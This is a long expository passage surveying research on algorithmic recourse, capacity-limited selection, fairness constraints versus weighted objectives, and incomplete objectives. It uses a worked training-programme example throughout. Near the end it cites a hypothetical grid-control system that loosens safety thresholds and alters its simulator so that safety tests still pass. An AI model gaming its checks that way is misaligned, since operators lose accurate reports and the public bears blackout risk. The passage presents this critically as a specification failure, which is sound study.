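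Most of that loss seems to come from the fairness terms. A version that penalised only burden gave 98.5% of rejected people a feasible action with an error rate of 0.417, although large gaps between black and white students remained. The mortgage results are less informative because every model's error rate was slightly above 0.5, and a rule that cannot separate good borrowers from bad ones can easily offer almost everyone a feasible action.

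### Equal costs and unequal rejection

Many researchers call recourse fair if the average cost is the same for the rejected members of each group. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, object that this ignores how many people each group has to send round again. If a rule rejects 100 people from one group and 1,000 from an equally large second group, at an average cost of 0.1 each, the second group bears ten times the total cost. They propose two measures that cover the whole population:

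group cost = average cost for rejected members × share of members rejected

social burden = average cost for qualified members who are rejected × share of qualified members rejected

Suppose recourse takes the same effort, c, for every applicant the training programme rejects. The usual measure then shows no unfairness. But the programme rejects 70% of group A and 94% of group B, so the average effort across each whole group is 0.70c for A and 0.94c for B. Among people who would benefit, it rejects 44% of A and 90% of B, so B's social burden is about twice A's.

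The example also connects recourse to the existing fairness rules for the selection. If recourse has the same cost c for everyone, the total burden on people who would benefit is c times the number of them rejected, which the 150/30 split already minimises. Minimising the burden on the worse-off group instead gives 77/103, the same split as equal opportunity. If recourse cost less for B than for A, the best split would move back towards A. A recourse term therefore changes the selection only when costs differ or when the objective accounts for how the burden is shared.

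Equal costs can also hide differences in who has any recourse. Boxer and Neill trained a simulated lender to equalise costs between men and women. In a sample of its decisions, it rejected 90% of qualified women and 70% of qualified men. Among those rejected, women were more likely to have no feasible action. The usual measure leaves such people out because they have no cost to average.

Barrainkua and colleagues reduce social burden by retraining a model repeatedly, each time giving more weight to qualified people who would have to do a lot to get accepted. The method does not need to know anyone's group. On American census data, using one common way of generating advice, it reduced the burden of the worst-off racial group from 1.28 to 0.79 while accuracy stayed at about 81%, but the gap between the groups grew from 0.01 to 0.16. Adjusting the thresholds to satisfy equal opportunity raised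 the worst-off group's burden to 1.55.

Part of the improvement came from accepting more people. The acceptance rate of the racial group with the lowest rate rose from 6% to 16%. A bank without a budget limit can also accept more people, but the training programme has only 180 places, however it trains its model.

### 250 people for 180 places

In the first year, everyone who scored 0.8 got into the training programme, while applicants at 0.7 depended on a lottery. The programme might therefore advise rejected applicants to raise their score to 0.8. Suppose 100 members of B who scored 0.5 do so, and the next year's applicants otherwise have the same scores as before. The programme then has 250 people at 0.8 for 180 places. A lottery among them gives each person a 72% chance, so about 28 of the 100 who followed the advice are turned down again.

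The programme's gain depends on whether the advice raised the applicants' chance of benefiting or only their scores. If a course in basic mathematics raised their chance to 0.8, the expected number of successes is 180 × 0.8 = 144. If they only learned how to fill in the form, their chance is still 0.5. The lottery gives 72 places to them and 108 to A, so the expected number is 36 + 86.4, or about 122. Researchers call the first case improvement and the second gaming.

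| What happens | Advised people who get in | Split of 180 places | Successes if improvement is real | Successes if only scores changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody receives advice | – | 150/30 | 141 | 141 |
| 100 people reach 0.8 and enter the lottery | 72 of 100 | 108/72 | 144 | 122 |
| 100 people reach 0.8 and have guaranteed places | 100 of 100 | 80/100 | 144 | 114 |
| Only 30 people receive advice and reach 0.8 | 30 of 30 | 150/30 | 144 | 135 |

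Real improvement by 100 people adds only three successes, because most of the places they win would otherwise have gone to applicants from A who were just as promising. Gaming reduces successes by 19. With the lottery, the programme gains successes only if the people who followed the advice have an average true chance of success above 0.76.

Boxer and Neill want legislation that either keeps decision rules consistent or requires institutions to honour their recommendations. In the example, the programme loses nothing by honouring them when the improvement is real, but it loses more to gaming. If the programme advises only 30 people, it also keeps every promise and produces 144 successes, but someone must choose the 30, and B ends up with no more places than it started with.

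The scores are identical under improvement and gaming, so the programme has to check later results to tell them apart. Of the 72 admitted people who had followed the advice, about 58 would succeed if they had improved and 36 if they had gamed the score. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an institution compare two routes to approval beforehand: the easiest one through features that cause creditworthiness, such as income, and the easiest one that also uses easily manipulated features, such as social media activity. If the second is much easier, the rule rewards manipulation. Dropping the manipulable features can leave some people without recourse, because the remaining features may be ones that nobody can change.

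### Advice that allows for competition

In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated what happens when rejected people keep improving and reapplying. Their simulations began with 100 people and ran for 50 rounds, each with ten places and eight to twelve newcomers. They define the reliability of recourse as the share of people who get a place, out of those who acted on advice and reached the previous round's winning score. By that definition, the reliability of recourse in the training programme's lottery is 72%.

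In one version, people either followed the advice exactly or did nothing. Reliability fell almost to zero when about half or more of the rejected people acted in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. The winning score barely moved, because many people reached exactly that score, as they do at 0.8 in the training programme. When people could overshoot or undershoot the advice, the winning score seldom stayed stable. A falling score also does harm, because people then do more work than they needed to. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that institutions measure how many people reapply, how much they improve and how many newcomers arrive, and use these figures to forecast the winning score before advising anyone.

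Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, builds the forecast into the advice. The objective, which the institution makes as small as possible, is

C − λV,

where C is the average cost of acting on advice and V, called validity, is the share of rejected people who get in afterwards. Both averages cover everyone rejected at first, including people who receive no advice. The weight λ sets how much cost an acceptance is worth. The algorithm works as follows:

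1. It calculates the highest score each rejected person could reach within a fixed budget of effort. People who cannot reach the old cutoff receive no advice.
2. It gives each of the others a target between the old cutoff and their highest reachable score, and chooses whom to advise.
3. It assumes that everyone advised acts, and recalculates the cutoff so that the same share of the population gets in as before.
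4. It adjusts the targets and the choice of people to reduce C − λV, taking account of how each adjustment moves the cutoff, and repeats the process.

Jabbari compared this with simpler policies on four real and two synthetic datasets. Advising everyone to reach the old cutoff made people spend effort but left their acceptance rate little better than if nobody had acted. Giving everyone a single higher target worked better. In the training programme, if the 100 members of B aimed for 0.85 instead of 0.8, they would all get in ahead of A's strongest applicants.

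Personal targets led to the highest acceptance rates, but they required a lot of effort. In one test on Californian income data with a large effort budget, 51% of rejected people gained acceptance with personal targets, at an average effort of 1.11. The common target achieved about the same rate at an average effort of 0.61. Another advantage of the common target is that an institution can publish it.

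Choosing whom to advise also saved effort. In one synthetic population, advising everyone who could reach their target raised the average effort from 0.148 to 0.223 but the acceptance rate only from 13.9% to 14.4%, so most of the extra effort was wasted. But selection can be unequal. On census data, the algorithm advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women, and the gain in acceptance was about twice as large for men.

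Jabbari acknowledges that the objective leaves out equity and that people accepted at first may lose their places. In the training programme, if acting on advice places a burden c on each person, the objective scores advising 100 people above advising 30 whenever λ is more than about 1.7 times c. Yet both policies produce 144 successes when the improvement is real. Advising 100 scores higher because the objective counts the 42 extra people from B who get in but not the 42 from A whom they displace. The objective also gives improvement and gaming the same value if they are equally burdensome, because it counts acceptances rather than successes.

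### Several institutions at once

A person refused by one bank can try another. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi, 2026) models many applicants and many providers, where each provider has a limited number of places. Each provider also has its own decision rule, so the cost c of satisfying it varies by provider. The model converts each cost into a value, e^(−γc), where a larger γ makes differences in cost matter more. A central planner then matches applicants to providers to maximize the total value within the capacity limits.

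Suppose two applicants each need a loan, and each of two banks can make one. Meeting the first bank's requirements takes either applicant 1 unit of effort. Meeting the second's takes Ana 2 units and Ben 5. Advising them separately would send both to the first bank, which can serve only one. With γ = 1, the planner sends Ben to the first bank and Ana to the second, for a total value of 0.50. If both could use the first bank, the total would be 0.74. Khotanlou and colleagues call the difference of 0.23 the welfare gap. Moving the second bank's loan to the first bank would close the gap without adding capacity.

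They tested this with 200 applicants and 15 providers on a credit dataset and on COMPAS. With the initial capacities, the planner achieved 84% of the ideal value on the credit data and 83% on COMPAS. Moving capacity freely between providers raised both to 100%, and penalising such moves gave 95% and 93%. These tests had as many places as applicants, so the best redistribution was certain to close the gap. With 180 places for 1,000 people, some of the gap would remain however the places were distributed.

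Khotanlou and colleagues also tried a concave welfare function, like those that favour the worse-off group in a selection. On COMPAS, it doubled the lowest value that any matched person received and reduced the total value by 3.4%. The lowest value leaves out people who receive no match, so it would be of little use for judging a system with far fewer places than applicants. Competing banks also have no central planner to move lending capacity between them, although a public employment service with several offices might have one.

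### Evidence from real applicants

Researchers have tested all these methods only on datasets or simulated people. The methods also rely on assumptions about how hard each change would be for the applicant. *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) points out that the field had not validated its premise that people will accept and act on the recommendation closest to their current situation. Experiments with people often don't test whether they act on the advice. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), participants rated advice for hypothetical cases, so the ratings measure only how actionable the advice seemed. *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse* describes the practical side of the problem as largely unexplored. There appears to be no published field trial that gave rejected applicants this kind of advice and then recorded whether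 they were later accepted.

The closest evidence on recourse comes from field experiments on credit scores. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* reports an experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying that their credit score was available to view. The messages reduced late payments and raised scores, which suggests that information alone can change behaviour. However, the borrowers were not responding to a refusal, and the messages did not promise a loan.

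A smaller experiment in Boston, *Nudging credit scores in the field*, sent text reminders to people on low and moderate incomes. Those with middling scores paid their bills more reliably, but their scores did not rise, possibly because good payments take longer to affect a score than bad ones. If so, applicants could follow the advice and still be turned down if they reapplied too soon. Scores fell among people who started with high scores.

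*Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* bears more directly on gaming. It reports an experiment that encouraged randomly chosen people to take a loan designed to build a credit record. On average, the loan had no effect on credit scores, though people who already had other loans did worse and those without did better. Scores predicted repayment as well as before, so the loan did not seem to help people raise their scores without becoming better borrowers.

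## Should fairness bind or be weighed?

Capacity has to bind, because a programme with 180 places cannot admit 181 people. Fairness leaves a choice. The training programme can keep the two groups' rates equal whatever that costs, or it can treat equality as one good among several and give some of it up when the cost is high. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers who estimated how fairness constraints would affect crime in Broward County, has argued for the second course with several groups of colleagues. Their argument has three steps:

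1. An institution should judge a decision rule by its consequences for people.
2. A fairness constraint fixes a statistic of the decisions, such as an error rate, which is not itself one of those consequences.
3. Some other affordable rule therefore exists that people with quite different values would all prefer.

If all three steps are right, the institution should drop the constraint and write whatever it values about fairness into its objective. The third step needs a theorem to support it because it does not follow from the first two. A constraint on a statistic might still happen to select a good rule.

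### A rule that nobody would choose

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, imagine a college that can admit a fixed share of its applicants. Each decision-maker values admitting an applicant at

chance of graduating + λ × (1 if the applicant belongs to an underrepresented group, otherwise 0).

Someone with λ = 0 cares only about the number of graduates, and someone with a large λ cares mostly about diversity. One rule strongly Pareto-dominates another if all of these people strictly prefer it. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for almost every possible population of applicants, some rule within the capacity limit strongly dominates any rule that satisfies equalised odds.

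The proof starts from a premise all these people share, that within a group the applicants most likely to graduate should be admitted first. A rule that is not dominated must therefore use a cutoff in each group. If the college requires equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate, the cutoff in one group determines the cutoff in the other, and the number of places then fixes both. These cutoffs also determine the admission rates among applicants who would not graduate, and even if those rates happen to be equal, a slight change in the population makes them unequal. To equalise them as well, the college has to admit some weaker applicants ahead of stronger ones from the same group.

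The training programme does this under equalised odds, where a 90/90 split produces 110 successes. Filling the same 90/90 split from the top of each group's ranking produces 127, so everyone in the class prefers it, whatever their λ. An 89/91 split gives B one more place and still produces 126.7.

The theorem is too narrow to fully support the argument. It does not apply to demographic parity or to equal opportunity alone, since an institution can satisfy either with a separate cutoff for each group. In the training programme, no selection gives both more total successes and more places for B than the 90/90 split, with 127 successes, or the 77/103 split, with 123. The theorem also does not establish the size of the improvement, which could be tiny. Finally, it assumes that the value of a selection is the sum of the values of admitting each person. This excludes people who care about equal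 error rates for their own sake, and they would not join the consensus.

Nilforoshan and colleagues get a starker result for counterfactual fairness, which in their example forces the college to admit applicants by lottery. The criterion requires that an applicant would have had the same chance of admission if they had belonged to another race, with their schooling and test scores changed in every way that race affects them. In the example, an applicant with any given score might have had any other score if their race had been different. The applicant with the best chance of admission must therefore have the same chance as an average over everyone in the other group. Since nobody in that group has a better chance, they must all have the same chance as that applicant. The same reasoning extends to all other applicants, so everyone has an equal chance of admission.

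### Levelling down

A constraint can also make one group worse off without making anyone better off, which philosophers call levelling down. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) give an example from diabetes screening in the United States, where there is no shortage of tests. They estimated the risk of diabetes for 18,000 adults in a national health survey and assumed that screening benefits people whose risk is above 1.5%, while below that level drawbacks such as time off work outweigh the benefit.

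With a single cutoff of 1.5% diabetes risk, doctors would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, they would have to lower the cutoff for white patients to about 1% and raise it for Asian patients to about 2.5%. White patients with risks between 1% and 1.5% would then get a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits on average, and Asian patients with risks between 1.5% and 2.5% would miss a test that would help them. Equalising the share of diabetes cases that doctors miss leads to similar cutoffs (0.9% and 2.5%) and harms the same kinds of patients.

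This objection is weaker when resources are scarce, because resources withheld from one group can go to the other. The same paper simulates a city with 5,000 white and 5,000 Black residents who have court dates, and a budget of $10,000 for their transport. Black residents live further from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Maximising attendance gets 730 more people to court and gives Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half of the rides reduces that gain to 710. The 20 lost appearances matter, but Black residents receive more rides in exchange.

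Both effects occur in the training programme. Demographic parity moves places from A to B, whereas adding equalised odds makes A worse off without benefiting B.

Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a middle course. They first discard every rule for which another rule does better for one group and no worse for the other, and then choose the fairest of the rest. If fairness means a small gap between the groups' benefits, helping nobody is perfectly fair, but the first step rules it out. In the training programme, that step leaves only selections that fill all 180 places from the top of each group's ranking. Of these, 77/103 has the smallest gap in successes. Nobody has to state how much a success in B is worth compared with one in A, which Viviano and Bradic think an institution would find hard to justify to the public. The fairness measure determines that trade-off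 instead, and here it gives up 18 successes.

### When a constraint helps, stalls or harms

Lending is the easiest place to examine the second step of the argument, since the consequences for borrowers come after the decision. Liu and colleagues plot the average change in a group's credit scores against the share of the group that receives loans. If the bank lends first to the applicants most likely to repay, the average change rises, peaks, and then falls as loans reach people likely to default, until beyond some lending rate the group's average score goes down.

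Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's score on average if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. Chances of repaying are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in a protected group and from 0.75 to 1 in the other group. A bank with a cutoff of 0.8 lends to 20% of the protected group and 80% of the other, and the protected group's average score rises by 7 points.

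Demographic parity forces the bank to choose one lending rate for both groups. The most profitable rate depends on how large the protected group is:

| Protected group's share of applicants | Lending rate in both groups | Change in protected group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | +8.3 |
| 20% | 50% | +6.3 |
| About 7% | 67% | 0 |
| 2% | 75% | −5.0 |

Parity helps the protected group when it makes up half of the applicants. At 20%, the group's scores still rise, but by less than they would without the constraint. At about 7%, its average score stops rising, and below that it falls. A bank with few protected applicants would rather make bad loans to them than give up good loans to everyone else.

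Equal opportunity is more cautious than parity in this example. If the protected group is tiny, parity pushes its lending rate towards 80% and lowers its average score by 8 points, whereas equal opportunity stops at a rate of about 58% and raises the average by 3.8 points. Liu and colleagues show that equal opportunity can also be the less cautious criterion, and that it can make a bank lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would without any constraint, so no general rule identifies the better criterion.

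They also find that penalising unequal rates instead of constraining them leads to the same range of outcomes. Their result therefore counts against the statistic whether an institution makes it bind or weighs it. They suggest that the bank instead maximise the protected group's average score while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. In the example, the best lending rate for the group is 33%, which raises its average score by 8.3 points and costs the bank about 11 per member of the group. But the bank would need a reliable forecast of how loans change scores, and the model covers only one round of lending.

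### Asking people for the weights

An institution that weighs fairness needs to get the weights from somewhere. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, propose asking the people involved what they value, writing the answers into a utility function, and maximising it within the budget. Their utility function is

average value of the outcomes − the sum over groups of λ × |spending per person in the group − spending per person overall|.

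The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, regardless of direction, and each group can have its own λ. Standard linear programming can find the best policy if the institution knows how its actions affect people. Otherwise the system learns these effects as it runs, just as an institution may have to find out who benefits from places on a programme.

Their main example is a public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, in Santa Clara County, California. The office could pay for clients' rides to court, since a missed date can lead to arrest and jail. Using data on 22,283 cases, they simulated ranking clients by how much each dollar spent on rides would raise their chance of attending. This favours people who live near the courthouse, because their rides are cheap, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. With a budget of about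 $80,000, the office would spend $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. The simulation assumes that rides cost $5 a mile and that everyone who gets a ride attends court.

In another simulation with an average budget of $5 per client, a mild penalty partly closed the gap. Under one learning method, spending per Vietnamese client was $3.36 below the average without the penalty and $2.21 below it with the penalty.

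Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 136 Americans to find out what weights people would choose. The survey described an imaginary place where half of the residents are Black, and Black residents live further from the courthouse on average. Most respondents would accept fewer court appearances to give more rides to Black residents. Democrats and Republicans both gave Black residents about 50% of the rides on average, but answers varied widely within each party. The researchers conclude that fixed rules may not reflect what people want.

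On another reading of the survey, the simple rule would have suited the average respondent, because half of the residents are Black and the average answer is almost exactly demographic parity. Respondents who disagreed with the rule also disagreed with each other, and a utility function does not determine whose λ should count. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that people may be unwilling to state such preferences at all, and suggest inferring the weights from choices between pairs of realistic scenarios.

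### Rights, audits and mistaken weights

Some people reject the premise that consequences are what matter. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, rather than quantities to maximise. An official therefore may not violate one person's rights even to prevent several similar violations by others. Someone who regards equal treatment as a right of this kind can accept the theorems about dominated rules and still refuse to replace a dominated rule, because a widely shared preference does not cancel a right.

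Nozick's view explains how a requirement could bind, but it does not support group parity in particular. His constraints protect individuals from being used for other people's benefit, and he rejected principles that require a distribution to fit a pattern, as demographic parity does. The 150/30 selection ignores group membership, so it respects a right not to lose a place because of one's group at least as well as the 90/90 selection does.

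Legal duties bind whatever philosophical view of fairness one holds. Viviano and Bradic treat these duties as limits on the set of permitted rules and look for the fairest efficient rule within that set. Where the law bars the use of race, it also bars weights for racial groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that policymakers use location or income instead.

The second step is harder to defend than it appears, because people can care about the decisions themselves. The utility function in *Learning to Be Fair* penalises unequal spending, which is a property of the decisions, and one version gives value to a ride even if it does not change whether the client attends. Once the objective can include such things, both sides agree that equality between groups may matter in itself, but they disagree about whether a large enough gain elsewhere could outweigh it.

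Another reply is that a better rule exists but the institution may not choose it. Managers who want to favour group A can choose a low weight for B's places and present the result as their considered judgement. An outsider can check demographic parity by counting places, but needs the scores and the weights to check a maximisation. Counting places is not enough to check equal opportunity, because nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have benefited. Even people who value fairness may not check it. In a survey of public-health researchers, *From Awareness to Action* (2026), 84% accepted some loss of accuracy for the sake of fairness, but 81% reported little or no monitoring of fairness.

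Honest managers can also get the weights wrong. Suppose the training programme counts each place for B as λ extra successes, as in the college example. At λ = 0.29 the best split is 130/50, but at 0.31 all 180 places go to B. The programme's large tied groups exaggerate the jump, and a penalty on the gap between the groups would move the split no further than 90/90. Still, few people could say with confidence whether their λ was 0.29 or 0.31.

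Prediction errors can also justify a constraint. Liu and colleagues prove that an institution that underestimates a disadvantaged group selects too few of its members, which widens the range of cases in which a fairness constraint helps. Suppose everyone in B has a chance of benefiting that is 0.25 higher than their score. The 150/30 split then produces 148.5 successes and the 90/90 split produces 149.5. Parity raises the total whenever the underestimate exceeds about 0.23. If the programme overestimates B instead, parity loses more successes than the scores suggest, so this argument for a constraint requires some evidence about the direction of the error.

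### How large the trade-off is in practice

If fairness cost very little, institutions could let it bind without much argument. Theory sets no upper limit on the cost, since Bachmat and Livni Navon constructed cases in which equal opportunity destroys almost the whole benefit of a programme. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no cost in four real settings:

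- mental-health outreach to 500 people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 school fundraising appeals on an American website, a hypothetical programme using real data.

Researchers trained many standard models, then set a separate threshold for each group to satisfy equal opportunity without changing the number of people or projects selected. Before this adjustment, the share of real cases that the models found was between 50% and 250% higher in one group than in the other. The adjustment substantially reduced these gaps on later data. The share of selections that were real cases changed by no more than one percentage point.

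In the training programme, equal opportunity lowers the comparable figure from 78% to 68%. Rodolfa and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their much smaller losses, although they did not test either fully. One is that their programmes have few places, so candidates just above and just below the cutoff are almost equally likely to be real cases, and swapping them makes little difference. The other is that their models may predict about equally well for each group.

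The training programme differs in both respects. It admits 18% of its applicants, whereas the Salvadoran programme would reach about 3% of students. It also has much less information about B than about A. With 90 places instead of 180, equal opportunity would lower its success rate only from 80% to about 75%. But the evidence for the first explanation is mixed, because in the Kansas data the loss stayed negligible at every programme size the researchers tried.

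The choice of measure also affects how large the trade-off looks. In 2018, Austria's public employment service began piloting AMAS, a system that predicts whether a jobseeker will soon find work. Those with good prospects get lower priority for support. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested a published version of the model on data about young jobseekers in Vienna. The model classified women as having good prospects 19 percentage points more often than men, although the real difference in finding work was only 9 points. Among people who did not find work, women were also more likely than men to have received this label, and so to miss out on support they needed.

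Adjusting the predictions towards equalised odds cut the 19-point gap to 2 points and reduced accuracy only from 67% to 64%. Achterhold and colleagues regard losses of this size as tolerable. But their figures imply that only about a third of these jobseekers found work, so a system that predicted failure for everyone would also be right about two-thirds of the time. The loss is clearer among people labelled as having good prospects, of whom 50% found work under the original labels but only 38% under the adjusted ones. The other 62% would have lost priority for support despite needing it.

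Measures of prediction can also omit later harms, although the Broward County estimates of violent crime did count consequences for victims. None of the four policy studies measured whether the help worked, so they cannot show whether equal opportunity changed how much good the programmes did.

The theorems compare a fair rule with the best possible one, but many institutions are far from the best possible rule and can improve accuracy and fairness together. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, tested this on American property taxes, using 26 million house sales from 95% of counties. Local assessors estimate each house's value, and their errors usually make owners of cheaper houses pay a larger share of their home's value in tax. In this study, a fair assessment is one without that pattern.

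The researchers first compared simple valuation models with models that used more information about each house. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 of 2,059 counties, and both improved in 907 of them. The researchers then added neighbourhood data from the Census to assessors' existing valuations. There were significant changes in 238 of 1,619 counties, and both measures improved in 229 of them.

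Crude models pull valuations towards the average, so they overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones, and better information corrects both errors. A perfect valuation would be fair by this standard, whereas demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. The study therefore supports collecting better data before accepting a trade-off, but it does not test how much a fairness constraint would reduce accuracy. Smith and colleagues add that the result may not hold for assessors who are already close to the best achievable accuracy.

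Greater accuracy can also make property taxes less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed against their valuations four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for people with expensive houses. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that in Baltimore, more accurate predictions were associated with smaller gaps between neighbourhoods, but accuracy had no correlation with racial fairness.

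## When the list of constraints is incomplete

Whether fairness binds or carries a weight, someone first has to put it on the list of requirements. A specification is incomplete if its objective and constraints together leave out something that the designers or the people affected care about. This can happen in several ways:

- An outcome is missing. A hospital's scheduling software maximises the number of patients treated, so it discharges people early and their relatives have to nurse them at home.
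- A group is missing. A bus company requires equal average waits in every district, but only some of its buses take wheelchairs, and nobody records how long wheelchair users wait.
- The constraint covers the wrong quantity. An ambulance service must answer 95% of calls within ten seconds. It hires more operators but no more drivers, so help arrives no sooner.
- The constraint covers the wrong population or period. A lender equalises approval rates among completed applications, although many members of one group give up on a form that exists only in English. A water company limits average use over a year, and its reservoir runs dry in August.
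- Nothing enforces the rule. A letting agency's policy forbids rejecting tenants who receive benefits, but its ranking software never checks the policy.

A wrong quantity can be hard to notice because the figures look right. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes a system meant to detect benefit fraud that instead predicts honest mistakes on application forms. Predicting those mistakes more accurately will not find more fraud. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarises four ways, identified in earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, that a proxy can fail once it becomes a target. Selecting for the proxy may also select for the error that separates it from the goal, or the relationship between the two may change at extreme values. Raising the proxy may not cause the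 goal to rise, or people may game it, like the applicants who learned only how to fill in the training programme's form.

All four failures involve something the designers tried to measure. If they leave an outcome out altogether, the damage depends on how hard the system optimises everything else.

### Optimising two attributes out of four

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person gives a system an objective that covers only some of the attributes the person cares about. The system then keeps changing the world to raise that objective as far as shared resources allow.

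Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the page. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the results are as follows:

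| What the system maximises | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four attributes | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Revenue and engagement | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| The same, with diversity at least 4 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 0 | 17.0 |
| The same, with diversity and well-being at least 4 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4 | 4 | 19.7 |

The damage may not show at first. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 3, and diversity and well-being each start at about 6.4, for a utility of 18.8. If the system takes resources equally from diversity and well-being, utility rises to 20 before it falls to 14.1. A short trial would therefore make the objective look good.

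Floors of 4 on the two omitted attributes recover almost all of the loss. The floors do not have to be exactly right, but floors of 7 would be too high and would reduce utility to 16. The larger problem is that someone has to name and measure an attribute before setting a floor on it, so floors cannot protect anything the designers have not thought of.

The zeros in the table follow from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, under which omitted attributes end at their minimum if the optimisation settles at a final state. The theorem assumes that raising any attribute uses up resources and that the objective always rises with the attributes it includes. It does not quantify how bad the final state is. In the recommender example, the loss stops growing at about 6 because diversity and well-being cannot go below zero.

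Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that when a platform earns revenue R, well-being can be at most 10 − R²/10, where negative values mean harm. Utility is revenue plus well-being, but the objective includes only revenue.

| Revenue | Highest possible well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | −30 | −10 |
| 30 | −80 | −50 |

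The theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a compact set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to states that are either unachievable or worse than that level. Under this condition, optimisation pushes utility below any given level if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it omits at least one.

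The proof for a utility level of zero starts with the achievable states whose utility is at least zero. By compactness, one of these states has the highest revenue, which here is 16.2, with well-being at −16.2. If well-being can fall further, the system can earn more than 16.2, and it will because it maximises revenue. Its utility will then be below zero, as it is in every achievable state with revenue above 16.2. The same argument works for −50 or any other level.

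Without compactness, unlimited loss is not guaranteed. If giving up one unit of well-being always yielded one unit of revenue, and people valued both equally, the system could trade well-being for revenue forever without changing utility. Unlimited loss therefore depends on trade-offs that get worse as the system keeps trading.

### Updating the objective

One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is for the system to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable objective would then be a real gain, but the system would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

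The other remedy is for a person to inspect the results at regular intervals and decide whether to keep the objective, replace it or switch the system off. At each inspection, the person includes in the objective the attributes that add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommender example, these are revenue and engagement when they start at 3, because raising a low attribute uses less of the limit. Once all four attributes reach 5, trading one for another no longer helps, and the person should stop the system.

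Utility rises between inspections if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. Without the assumption about waste, the system might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first inspection, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shape of utility and the resource limit.

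Updating the objective still requires knowing about everything that matters. In the model, the person sees the whole state of the world at every inspection, including well-being. But a company that could not measure well-being when it wrote the objective may not notice if well-being later collapses.

### Fixed objectives and capable systems

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information an objective must contain to be safe. They study objectives that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them, and that stay fixed after the system starts.

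One example from Marklund and colleagues is software that runs an electricity grid and whose objective is based on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the tests still pass, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The grid company could forbid both actions once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that too many failures are possible to list in advance.

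A bad objective does more harm when the system pursuing it is more capable. A robot that has learned nothing just falls over, so its objective matters little. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective would rearrange the world to satisfy it, and the result would probably suit nobody. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below some threshold between these two outcomes. The definition is broad, because if the threshold is at the top of that range, anything worse than a useless system counts as a catastrophe.

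They prove that a safe objective must contain at least this many bits of information about the designer's preferences:

K / a.

K measures the information needed to pick out a safe outcome reliably, and a is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. Dividing by a matters because the designer's intended safe outcome may be impossible, so the objective also has to rank the alternatives correctly.

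A toy case in the paper shows why. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The outcomes can be sorted into a million lists, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designer does not know which, so the highest-scoring outcome on nearly every list must be safe. If random behaviour is safe 95% of the time and the designer wants at least 90%, the objective needs about 8.5 bits per list, or at least 8.5 million bits (about one megabyte) in total.

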